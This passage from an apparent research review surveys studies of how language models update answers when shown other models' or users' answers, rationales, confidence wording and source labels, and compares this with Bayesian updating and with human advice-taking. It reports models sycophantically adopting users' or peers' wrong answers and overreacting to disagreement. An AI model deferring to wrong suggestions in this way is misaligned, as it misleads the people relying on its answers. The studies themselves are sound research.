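Seeing its own answer pushed Gemma the other way. The next table shows how many percentage points, on average, each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure. It covers the three models for which Kumaran and colleagues could make the comparison.

| Supplier | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
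| No answer | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| No answer | Visible | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Visible | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

When the supplier gave no answer, the receiver had no new information, so if it could see its first answer, it should have been as confident as before. Gemma 3 12B was 21 points overconfident in this case. When the supplier disagreed and the first answer was hidden, it was 30 points underconfident. When the supplier disagreed and the first answer was visible, the two errors largely cancelled out, and in Gemma 3 27B they cancelled almost perfectly. A test that always showed the first answer would have measured almost ideal average confidence and missed two large errors.

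Whether the errors cancel depends on the model. GPT-4o's final confidence was 25 points too low even when it could see its own answer. When the supplier disagreed, it changed 84% of its answers if it could see them and 88% if it could not. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 39% and 74%. The two Gemma models overreacted to disagreement by factors of 2.58 and 3.40, and GPT-4o by a factor of 2.44. GPT-4o's factor is probably too high, because its confidence fell well short even without advice, and the calculation counts that loss as a response to the supplier.

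OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, also changed its answers less often when it could see them (18%) than when it could not (43%), although the researchers tested it on only 150 questions per condition. They had no access to its probabilities, so they could not tell whether it overreacted. The one complete exception was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which seems not to have understood the advice at all. It changed its answer more often when the supplier agreed (47%) than when it disagreed (34%), and the stated accuracy had no effect.

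Psychologists call the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it *choice-supportive bias*. Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations for what they saw. The first was that the model copied its earlier answer. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed 75% of these answers, compared with 9% when they left its own answer in place, so its final answer still depended on the question. The second was that models give more weight to text in the context than to facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the information was in the context. The model still changed fewer answers when its first answer was visible (17%) than when it was hidden (33%).

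The third explanation was that any earlier answer would act as an anchor, whoever gave it. To test this, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The effect disappeared: 33% of answers changed when the first answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have weakened the answer's influence. Even so, the effect seems to have occurred because the context presented the answer as the receiver's own.

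A later study, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), more cleanly separates the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own from the effect of the model having chosen it. The researchers took questions with four options, placed each option in turn in the model's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The model would therefore not have given at least three of the four answers attributed to it. Six open-weight models were still more confident in an answer when it appeared as theirs, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The difference also appeared in arithmetic problems and in questions without listed options.

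These models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but it totalled between 198% and 315% when each option was presented as the model's own answer. The totals were 135% to 243% when the user supplied the options, so the models were overconfident in the user's answers too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat an answer's presence in their own turn as evidence that they had good grounds for it. This makes some sense as a rule of thumb, because a model usually writes the answer it considers most likely. But the rule fails when someone else put the answer there, and it counts the same grounds twice when the model can still work out the answer itself.

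The bias extends beyond factual questions and confidence scores. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B treat options they had chosen very differently from options they had rejected. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that how readily models join a unanimous majority in a debate depends on what they can see of their own earlier answers. A developer who trims old messages to save space may therefore unintentionally change how much the models defer to one another.

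### The comparison with people

The condition most like human advice experiments is the one in which the receiver can see its first answer and the supplier disagrees, because people in those experiments remember their first estimates. In that condition, Gemma 3 12B stayed about 9 points too close to its original view, which looks like ordinary egocentric discounting. Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) moved their forecasts 41% of the way toward advice from a personal AI and 44% of the way toward advice from a human expert, close to the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

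Gemma's caution may resemble people's only superficially. It combined a strong bias toward its own answer with a strong overreaction to the supplier's, and it vanished once Gemma's own answer was hidden. Researchers can't erase a person's memory of an estimate to test whether human caution has the same two parts. In the closest human comparison, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's participants were more accurate when they could not first form a view of their own, whereas Gemma's confidence became far less accurate when its first answer was hidden and the supplier disagreed. GPT-4o gave way too much even when its own answer was visible, while people usually give way too little.

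Models and people look most alike in how they treat answers presented as their own. Putting an unchosen option in a model's own turn is much like the label swap by Trouche and colleagues, and the result is much the same. In both cases, the preference depends on the label rather than on any reasons the chooser once had.

Useless computer-generated advice also swayed Yaniv's participants, but nobody had told them it was made up. Gemma's prompt, by contrast, gave the supplier's accuracy and the accuracy expected by chance in the same sentence.

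### Later models

Later studies test parts of this pattern on newer models, though usually without measuring the receiver's confidence. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. For each question a model had answered correctly, they added a sentence saying that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The percentages below show how often the model switched to that option.

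| Model | Source 20% accurate | Source 50% accurate | Source 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

The 50% column is not comparable with Gemma 3's coin toss, because many of these questions have ten options. On a ten-option question, a source that is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly names any particular wrong option only about 6% of the time, so its answer should multiply the odds on the option it names by nine. For a question with *K* options, Kawada and Kellis's general formula adds ln(*K* − 1) to the source's usual ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The receiver should still switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than the receiver's confidence in its own answer, provided the receiver also spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other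 options.

By that rule, a receiver should keep its answer against a source that is right 90% of the time only if it is more than 90% sure. GPT-5.4 kept its answer, or at least avoided the suggested one, in about nine cases out of ten. It may be discounting good advice, or it may be almost certain of most questions it gets right. The experiment cannot distinguish these because it did not record the model's probabilities. Qwen3-32B followed a source that is usually wrong as often as one that is nearly always right, which only a very odd spread of confidence would justify. Gemma-4-31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adjusted in the right direction for the source's accuracy, as Gemma 3 had, but it is unknown whether they adjusted by the right amount. The researchers switched off reasoning in all four models where they could.

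Newer models also differ widely in how readily they accept an answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, and found that they accepted a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. In a related test, in which half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 98% and 27%. Both models come from the same developer and were given the same kind of evidence. Different priors could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely that both models weighted the evidence correctly.

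Shapira and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for overreaction, that training on human ratings teaches models to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues had proposed training on human preferences as a possible cause, but noted that trying to please users should inflate agreement as well as disagreement. A habit learned in that training could persist even when the user won't see the answer, so the test counts more against deliberate flattery than against the training as a cause.

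A model can overreact or underreact relative to Bayes' rule, and *BASIL* (2025) separates the two errors. Social pressure from a user made overreactions worse, but it usually moved underreactions closer to the right answer by accident, much as Gemma's two errors offset each other. A model's average error can therefore fall without its judgement improving.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that models come close to Bayesian updating by default and that the beliefs of large models correlate moderately with the correct ones. But a correlation mostly measures whether beliefs move in the right direction, so a receiver that always moved two and a half times too far could still score well. The models also kept deviating from Bayes' rule when the researchers told them to follow it.

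Kumaran and colleagues found that a receiver's initial confidence strongly predicted whether it would change its answer, but this may not carry over to debates. Hao and colleagues found confidence almost useless as a predictor among their copies of GPT-4o. Copies that kept their answers had stated an average confidence of 97.4% in the first round, and those that switched only after seeing their peers' responses had stated 96.7%. An implicit measure of confidence separated the groups slightly better, at 89% and 86%, but scores within each group varied far more than that. The methods explain part of the conflict. Kumaran and colleagues averaged many questions at each level of confidence, which hides how unpredictable single answers are. Stated confidence is also a weak predictor when it is nearly always above 95%, because it varies so little.

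The best evidence that a model can weigh a supplier properly comes from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which uses a different kind of task. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model decides three times whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. Each scenario states how the partner performs and what every action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 99% of the time and got all three decisions right in 314 scenarios. The other six models chose correctly between 81% and 93% of the time.

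Like Gemma, the weaker models sometimes adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the best plan was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective one after a failure. They also paid for unnecessary checks, Sonnet 5 in 29 of the 32 cases where checking was a waste of money. Giving models the correct probabilities removed some errors and introduced others, so poor estimates of the partner were not the only problem.

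GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a current model can make the right decision when told how reliable its partner is. The scenarios don't test whether a model is attached to its own earlier answer, because it has none, or whether it can judge an argument, because it is given only the partner's record and the rules of the task.

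## What a rationale adds to a bare answer

A model that receives only a bare answer can judge it only by comparing it with its own answer and using any information it has about the supplier's record. With a rationale, it can also examine the reasons given for the answer. Whether those reasons should make the answer more convincing depends on what they contain, but models sometimes give weight to rationales that contain nothing useful.

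### What should change the receiver's mind

Some rationales contain evidence that the receiver can check. A supplier that reports 127 for 4 × 28 + 15, and writes that 4 × 28 is 112, gives the receiver a multiplication to repeat. If the receiver also gets 112, the supplier's track record hardly matters, because the answer is now as reliable as the receiver's own check. If the supplier instead writes that 4 × 28 is 122, the same check exposes the mistake, and the receiver should trust the answer less than if it had come with no rationale.

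A rationale can also be a sign that the supplier did the work, even if the receiver checks none of it. Suppose a supplier is right 90% of the time when it works through a question and 60% of the time when it guesses, and it does each equally often. Its bare answers are then right 75% of the time. On a question with two possible answers, that is worth ln 3, or 1.10 logits. If the supplier shows working only when it has done the work, an answer with working is right 90% of the time and is worth 2.20 logits. In general, the extra weight a rationale deserves is

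ln [P(rationale | answer right) / P(rationale | answer wrong)]

In the example, 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones come with working. That is a ratio of three, so the working adds ln 3, the missing 1.10 logits. But a language model can write plausible working for almost any answer, including one that someone else chose for it. If guesses come with working as often as careful answers do, the ratio is one and the working adds nothing.

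The same formula gives no weight to text that merely sounds like an argument. A supplier could say of any answer that it suits the question and has no obvious flaws. Such text might even reasonably lower the receiver's confidence, since a supplier with real reasons would probably have given them.

### One wrong answer, presented four ways

Hao and colleagues tested which of these affects models by holding a wrong answer fixed and varying what came with it. The receiver saw a multiple-choice question, a correct answer labelled as its own previous answer, and a wrong answer from one peer, then answered again. The peer either gave only its answer or added an assertion that the answer was correct, a passage of generic text that did not help solve the question, or a plausible argument about the question. For a question about a patient with a sinus infection, the peer argued that the spread of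 her symptoms to the ears and throat pointed to an immune disorder. The table shows the percentage of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| An assertion that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

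The plausible argument persuaded all three models more often than the generic text did, by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the other effects varied by model. The assertion had no effect on GPT-4o but raised Qwen3-Plus's rate by 14 points. Compared with the assertion, generic text raised GPT-4o's rate by 13 points, left Qwen3-Plus's about the same and halved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The drop in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate is roughly how a rational receiver might respond to a supplier that writes at length without giving reasons.

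These rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed liable to abandon a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. The "previous answer" in the prompt matched GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had originally chosen the answer the peer was now proposing, so by switching it may have been returning to its first answer. Choosing questions this way also makes GPT-4o look more easily swayed than the other two models, which may have been able to answer more of them correctly.

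Differences between the rows are more trustworthy because every row uses the same 500 cases. But the messages also differ in length. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the plausible argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. A model that gave more weight to longer messages, regardless of their content, would produce GPT-4o's column. This doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's column, where adoption fell when the longer generic text replaced the assertion.

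Repeat experiments on GPT-4o also suggest that length is not the whole explanation. With new peer messages and the same 500 cases, generic text raised adoption by only 2 points over the bare answer, and the plausible argument raised it by another 12. In a smaller test with 145 cases, generic text again added 2 points, this time over the assertion, and the argument added 22. The effect of generic text on GPT-4o ranges from 2 to 13 points depending on the wording, while an argument about the question has a clear effect every time.

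These results don't establish that the models gave the arguments too much weight. The peer was wrong in every case, so the best policy was to ignore it, but a receiver could not know that. If peers outside the laboratory write specific arguments more often for right answers than for wrong ones, a receiver should find such arguments persuasive, even though they will sometimes mislead it. Judging whether the models weighted the arguments properly also requires cases in which the peer is right.

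### Reasons for right and wrong answers

In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning.

The peers' reasoning changed 487 answers that the receiving models had kept both after reconsidering and after seeing the peers' bare answers. Slightly more of these changes were harmful (166) than helpful (146), and the other 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

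That count depends on how many receivers were initially right and how many had a correct peer to learn from. Hao and colleagues therefore also compared receivers that were initially right with receivers that were initially wrong but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers shared the receiver's own answer. They used only receivers that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone. When peers gave bare answers, 24% of the initially right receivers switched to a peer's wrong answer and 33% of the initially wrong receivers switched to the correct one. When peers also gave their reasoning, the figures were 32% and 40%. GPT-4o distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the reasons made it more likely to switch in both directions without improving its ability to tell them apart.

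That tendency came mostly from receivers whose answer was in the minority. When none of its four peers shared its correct answer, a receiver switched to a wrong one 68% of the time after seeing bare answers and 96% of the time after seeing answers with reasoning. When three of the four peers agreed with it, it switched about 6% of the time either way.

Reading their peers' answers and reasoning made individual copies more accurate but did not improve the group's decision. On disputed questions, individual accuracy was 37% at first, 42% after reconsidering alone, and 46% after reading the peers' answers and reasoning. When the five copies voted on all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time, whether the copies had reconsidered alone or read the reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong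 on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

An individual correction helps a vote only if it changes which answer has the most support, so when a copy joins a majority that is already right, individual accuracy rises but the vote's accuracy doesn't. The exact tie is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.59 points to a gain of 0.59. It also comes from copies of one model after a single exchange, and different models might benefit more from one another's reasoning. Still, the comparison suggests that exchanging reasoning takes extra computation to achieve what GPT-4o could achieve by thinking again.

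### How much of a message's influence comes from its reasons

Batra and colleagues measure shifts in preference instead of counting switches. They built MAD Bench, a set of 2,400 questions split equally among three areas: knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, which includes deciding whether to refuse a harmful request. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face term limits, can be used only to tell whether a model changes its position.

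Batra and colleagues had three copies of the same model answer each question and then debate it for three rounds. They also ran a reflection control for the same number of rounds. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. To measure a model's preference at any point, they added the opening of a final answer to its context and recorded the probability of each option coming next.

The experiment on reasons used cases from the first exchange in which at least one peer disagreed with the receiver, with parts of the peers' messages removed in some versions. Compared with no message, the peers' final-answer lines alone moved Qwen3.5-9B 0.59 logits towards the peer's answer, the reasoning without those lines moved it 1.31, and the full messages moved it 1.95.

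Suppose the receiver assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 20% to the peer's. The final-answer line alone would lower its confidence in its own answer to 69%, the reasoning alone would lower it to 52%, and the full message would lower it to 36%. Only the full message would change its answer, although the reasoning alone would come very close.

Reasoning accounts for 69% of the sum of the two partial effects on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B. The share on Qwen3.5-9B is similar for knowledge (66%), safety (72%) and values (70%) questions. Values is the only domain with a figure for all three models, and the share there is between 66% and 70% for each.

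The answer and the reasons combine differently in different models. On Qwen3.5-9B, their separate effects add up almost exactly to the effect of the full message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full message has 0.69 logits more influence than the sum of its parts, so the answer and the reasons seem to reinforce each other. On Gemma-4-E4B, the full message has 0.43 logits less influence than the sum, which is consistent with the two parts partly repeating the same information.

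Batra and colleagues removed only the final-answer line, so the "reasoning alone" probably often still contains the answer, because people and models tend to name an answer while arguing for it. It is also much longer than the line it is compared with. The 69% figure is best read as the share of influence that comes from everything before the last line. The experiment also does not test whether a shift of 1.95 logits is too large, because it does not compare the shift with how often the disagreeing peers were right.

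Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, removed the answers more thoroughly. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and questions on which some of a group's first answers were right and some were wrong. They took correct and wrong rationales from these debates, deleted every stated answer and every reference to an option, and matched each pair in length.

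The receiving models favoured the right answer by 2.0 to 5.5 logits more after reading the correct rationale than after reading the wrong one, depending on the model and question set. Neither length nor a stated answer can explain the difference, so the models must have responded to the content. This is the clearest sign that a rationale can work as evidence and not only as persuasive text.

Zhao and colleagues' averages also imply that nearly all of this difference came from the correct rationales. Compared with a neutral message, a correct rationale moved the receivers 1.7 to 5.9 logits towards the right answer, while a wrong one never moved them more than about 0.3 logits away from it. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, wrong rationales moved Qwen3-4B about 1.1 logits towards the right answer, possibly because a failed attempt can still mention helpful facts.

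This seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding that plausible wrong arguments persuade. But a stronger model wrote their arguments to defend a wrong answer, and that answer appeared alongside them. Much of a wrong rationale's effect may come from the conclusion attached to it. Gong and colleagues got receivers to switch to wrong answers by changing little more than the conclusion of a correct rationale.

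Zhao and colleagues also compare full responses with short messages that only back an answer. On GPQA, a context containing a peer's original correct response typically moved a receiver about as far as two short messages backing the right answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, it moved the receiver further than three such messages. Three short messages naming the right answer were still enough to raise the receivers' accuracy from 31% to 66%. Accuracy stayed at 31% when the messages withheld the answer, and fell to 26% when they contained rationales from a different question, which may have distracted the models.

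### Answers settled before the receiver reasons

A model that receives a rationale could work through the question again before deciding on an answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether debaters do this. They took responses in which a debater had changed its answer, deleted its written reasoning, and made it answer immediately after reading its peers' responses. If the immediate answer matched the one it had switched to, the debater had not needed its written reasoning to reach that answer.

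In debate, where a model reads its peers' responses, the change came before the model started writing for 65.4% of the changed answers on Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% on Gemma-4-E4B. In the reflection control, where the model reconsiders alone, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%, so most of those changes happened during writing.

In 97 to 99% of cases where receivers kept their answers, they had favoured those answers from the start. Receivers therefore seldom favour a peer's answer on first reading and then return to their own after reasoning. If written reasoning protected receivers against bad rationales, such reversals should be more common.

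The researchers ran two further checks on Qwen3.5-9B. Replacing the debater's reasoning with a neutral sentence, repeated to the same length, left the difference between debate and reflection at 47 points, so the result does not depend on forcing an answer unusually early. Replacing it with reasoning the model had written for another question shrank the difference from 43 points to 5, mostly because the reflection rate rose from 22% to 48%, while the debate rate fell only from 65% to 53%. One possible reason is that unrelated reasoning may weaken a model's tendency to keep its previous answer, even without peers. Over half of the changes in debate still matched the final answer after a page of irrelevant text.

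A model that decides early may still have considered the rationale carefully, because it can compare the rationale with what it knows as it reads, before writing anything. On simple factual questions, that comparison may be enough. Qwen3.5-9B settled every change of answer on factual exam questions immediately, compared with about three-quarters of its changes on moral questions.

The test also leaves out questions with numerical answers, because the researchers needed a list of options to measure a preference. Writing out the steps should help most on sums such as 4 × 28 + 15. Between a third and a half of the changes were not yet settled when the debater began to write, so its reasoning may still have affected them.

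### The same rationales read by people and models

The experiments on human advice suggest that people would discount advice less if they could see the reasons for it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how the same rationales affect people's and models' judgements of plausibility. The study used 100 everyday questions, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it.

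Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 plausibility ratings from people recruited online and 13,600 from 17 language models. Raters scored each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The table shows how far the average rating moved from its level without any argument. It separates OpenAI's models from the rest because models tend to favour text from their own family.

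| Argument | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| For | Wrong | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against | Correct | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Both | Correct | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
| Both | Wrong | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. More surprisingly, people found correct answers less plausible after reading an argument for them (first row). Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less plausible. Someone who reads a careful argument that a music teacher might be in a music room may start to wonder what the catch is. The models' ratings of correct answers, by contrast, rose on average.

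People also seem to have marked some answers down because the argument was strained. One question asked what Quinn would want to do after moving to a new house. For the wrong answer, "reload his things", GPT-4o argued that reloading could mean rearranging the furniture. People's average rating fell by 1.2 points, while both groups of models raised theirs by a full point. One example cannot establish a general difference, but it illustrates that a fluent argument can be weak evidence. A reader who notices that the best available argument for an answer is poor has a reason to doubt the answer.

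Arguments against an answer had more effect than arguments for it. This is partly because a correct answer already rated above 4 can fall much further on the scale than it can rise. But opposing arguments still had the larger effect in an analysis that adjusted for the starting rating. People and models rated correct answers lower after reading both the argument for and the argument against.

Palta and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of an argument and how far it moved the ratings. This is weak evidence about the length problem in Hao and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-4o wrote all the arguments in Palta and colleagues' study from the same instructions, and they are rarely longer than two sentences.

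The comparison between people and models has other limits. Raters were told to take the argument into consideration, which invites them to change their ratings. People's ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could have contributed to the shifts. Nobody rated an answer that a supplier had endorsed without giving reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the endorsement.

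### Why some experiments find almost no effect

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* that when four simulated peers all gave the same wrong answer, adding a one-line reason raised adoption of that answer by only 2.1 percentage points on a large set of exam questions. This is much smaller than the 23-point difference between a bare answer and a plausible argument on GPT-4o, but the two experiments tested very different things.

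For every question, the one-line reason was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which gave the receiver nothing to check. By Bayes' rule it should have received almost no weight, and the models gave it almost none. The result is close to the 2 points that generic text added in the repeat experiments by Hao and colleagues. As in those experiments, the average hides differences between models. The reason raised adoption in only 14 of the 23.

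The number of peers may have mattered too. Four unanimous peers are persuasive even without reasons, and may already have won over most of the receivers that a weak reason could sway. Repeating the same sentence four times also adds no information after the first. But reasons can still matter when a receiver is outnumbered. Among the copies of GPT-4o that started with a correct answer, real reasoning had its largest effect on those that no peer supported.

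On hard science questions, several of the models that Hussain and Nielbo tested abandoned more than 90% of their correct answers when shown the majority's answer without a rationale, so adding one could have little further effect. This ceiling cannot explain the small average effect of rationales on the exam questions, where the majority's answer alone overturned fewer than a quarter of correct answers, leaving plenty of room for a better argument to overturn more.

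The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) describes groups of models that shared their rationales. In one version, the researchers shuffled the rationales so that they no longer belonged to the answers beside them. On one set of questions, final accuracy was 88.0% with the real rationales and 88.7% with the shuffled ones. On a harder set, accuracy was again nearly equal, at a little over 40%.

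Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models benefit from sharing rationales because they follow the reasons for each answer. Rationales could still change many individual models' answers without changing the group's accuracy, if helpful and harmful revisions cancel out, as they did in the votes by copies of GPT-4o.

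## Confidence wording and source labels

Along with an answer and the reasons for it, the receiving model often sees cues about the supplying model's confidence and identity. The supplying model may write "probably" or "definitely", and the developer may describe it as usually right, as a professor, or as another copy of the receiving model. These cues don't change the argument, but some of them are evidence about whether the answer is right.

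### Which cues are evidence

Confidence wording and source labels, like rationales, deserve weight to the extent that they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

A track record is the most useful cue because it directly estimates the supplier's accuracy, the *r* in Bayes' rule. However, it has to come from similar questions. *Σ-Mem* (2026) points out that a peer reliable at mathematical reasoning may still fail at questions that require retrieving facts. The paper proposes a memory that holds a separate record for each peer and type of task, and updates it after each outcome.

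Status is an indirect sign of accuracy. A professor probably answers questions in their field better than a stranger, so the title helps a receiving model that knows nothing else about the source. If the model already knows how often this professor is right on such questions, the title should add almost no information.

Confident wording is informative only if a supplier's confidently worded answers are right more often than its hedged ones. Suppose a supplier uses confident wording in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and hedges in the rest. Confident wording then raises the log-odds that an answer is right by only ln(95/90), or 0.05 logits. A hedge lowers them by ln 2, or 0.69 logits, because hedges appear in 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A receiver should largely ignore this supplier's confident wording but give substantial weight to its hedges.

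Group membership is usually unrelated to accuracy. Model family is a partial exception, because related models are more likely to share mistakes. Agreement from a model in the receiving model's own family therefore deserves slightly less weight than agreement from an equally accurate model in another family.

### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) tested committees of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models on clinical questions. In their experiment on confidence, a model saw a wrong answer from its peers that it had not chosen when working alone. The peers gave no reasons. The model adopted the answer in 42 of 100 cases when the peers stated it categorically and in 14 when they hedged. In 29 cases only the categorical version changed the model's answer, and in one case only the hedged version did.

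This looks like a weakness that people share, since they also tend to trust confident advisers more. However, Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who were "absolutely certain" persuaded models less often than peers who stated the same wrong answer plainly. Their finding is compatible with the earlier result, which compared categorical answers with hedged ones. Persuasiveness could rise as the wording goes from hedged to plain, then fall when the supplier insists.

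The wording in Ni's *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) supports this reading. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, 300 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in seven repeated checks, and added a note naming a wrong option. The assertive note was "The answer is B", and the hedged one was "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure". The assertive note raised the error rate by 16 percentage points more than the hedged one, and by 27 points more when a false argument followed. The assertive note adds no emphasis and almost exactly matches the message from one of Hussain and Nielbo's plain peers, so its larger effect comes from leaving out the doubt.

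Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern across 14 open-weight models and about 42,000 factual questions. A user suggested an answer in one of 21 wordings, and "not very sure" was the least persuasive, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. That wording is ambiguous, since "I am not very sure that the answer is X" can express either doubt about X or weak support for it. Still, hedging seems to reduce a supplier's influence whether the supplier is right or wrong, so a developer who made every supplier hedge would prevent some harmful revisions but also some helpful ones.

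None of these experiments shows that models discount hedges by the right amount. The peers in the clinical study were always wrong, so the study could not measure whether a hedged answer is less likely to be right. Whether the gap between 42% and 14% is sensible depends on how often real suppliers are right when they hedge.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Models can also express confidence as a number, which makes it easier to compare with accuracy. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. Each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. But neither reported a confidence below 60%, and in 577 cases the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the debate later corrected.

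Confidence was an even poorer guide to correctness in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which studied debates between similar models about whether claims were grounded in evidence. After the second round, a debater's stated confidence correlated at only 0.10 with whether it was right, but at 0.69 with its first-round confidence. Answers with a stated confidence between 60% and 70% were right 63% of the time, while those between 90% and 100% were right about 58% of the time. A receiver in these debates should therefore have given the most confident answers slightly less weight than those in the 60% to 70% range.

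Discussion can also make confidence less informative about whether an answer is right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that average confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those that ended with a right one. Final confidence was near 90% for wrong answers, only modestly lower than for right ones. The gap had therefore narrowed by about five points during discussion.

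That suggests asking for each model's confidence before the models talk, but the evidence is mixed. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, confidence was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones after the second round (0.61) than after the first (0.54), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are too low to justify deferring to the more confident debater.

Researchers can improve confidence scores by *calibrating* them, or adjusting them to match how often the model is right. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) compares calibrated and raw scores in debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi, a Microsoft model. On one set of exam questions, accuracy was 83.5% with calibrated scores and 80.1% with raw ones. When two models disagree, a receiver needs the one with the right answer to have the higher score, but with the raw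 scores in the study, it often didn't.

Calibrated confidence scores help only if the models that receive them use them properly, so *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains models both to state such scores, from 0 to 10, and to take account of other models' scores. Without this training, the most stubborn model may have the most influence. In the groups that *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes, models that seemed more confident had more influence, and influence was highly correlated with stubbornness, although more competent models also had more influence.

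### Track record and professional status

Batra and colleagues tested the effects of track record and status separately. The receiver saw its own earlier argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. A note described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They also varied the quality of the peer's argument and swapped which answer each side defended. The table shows how far each change moved the receiver towards the peer's answer, in logits.

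| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
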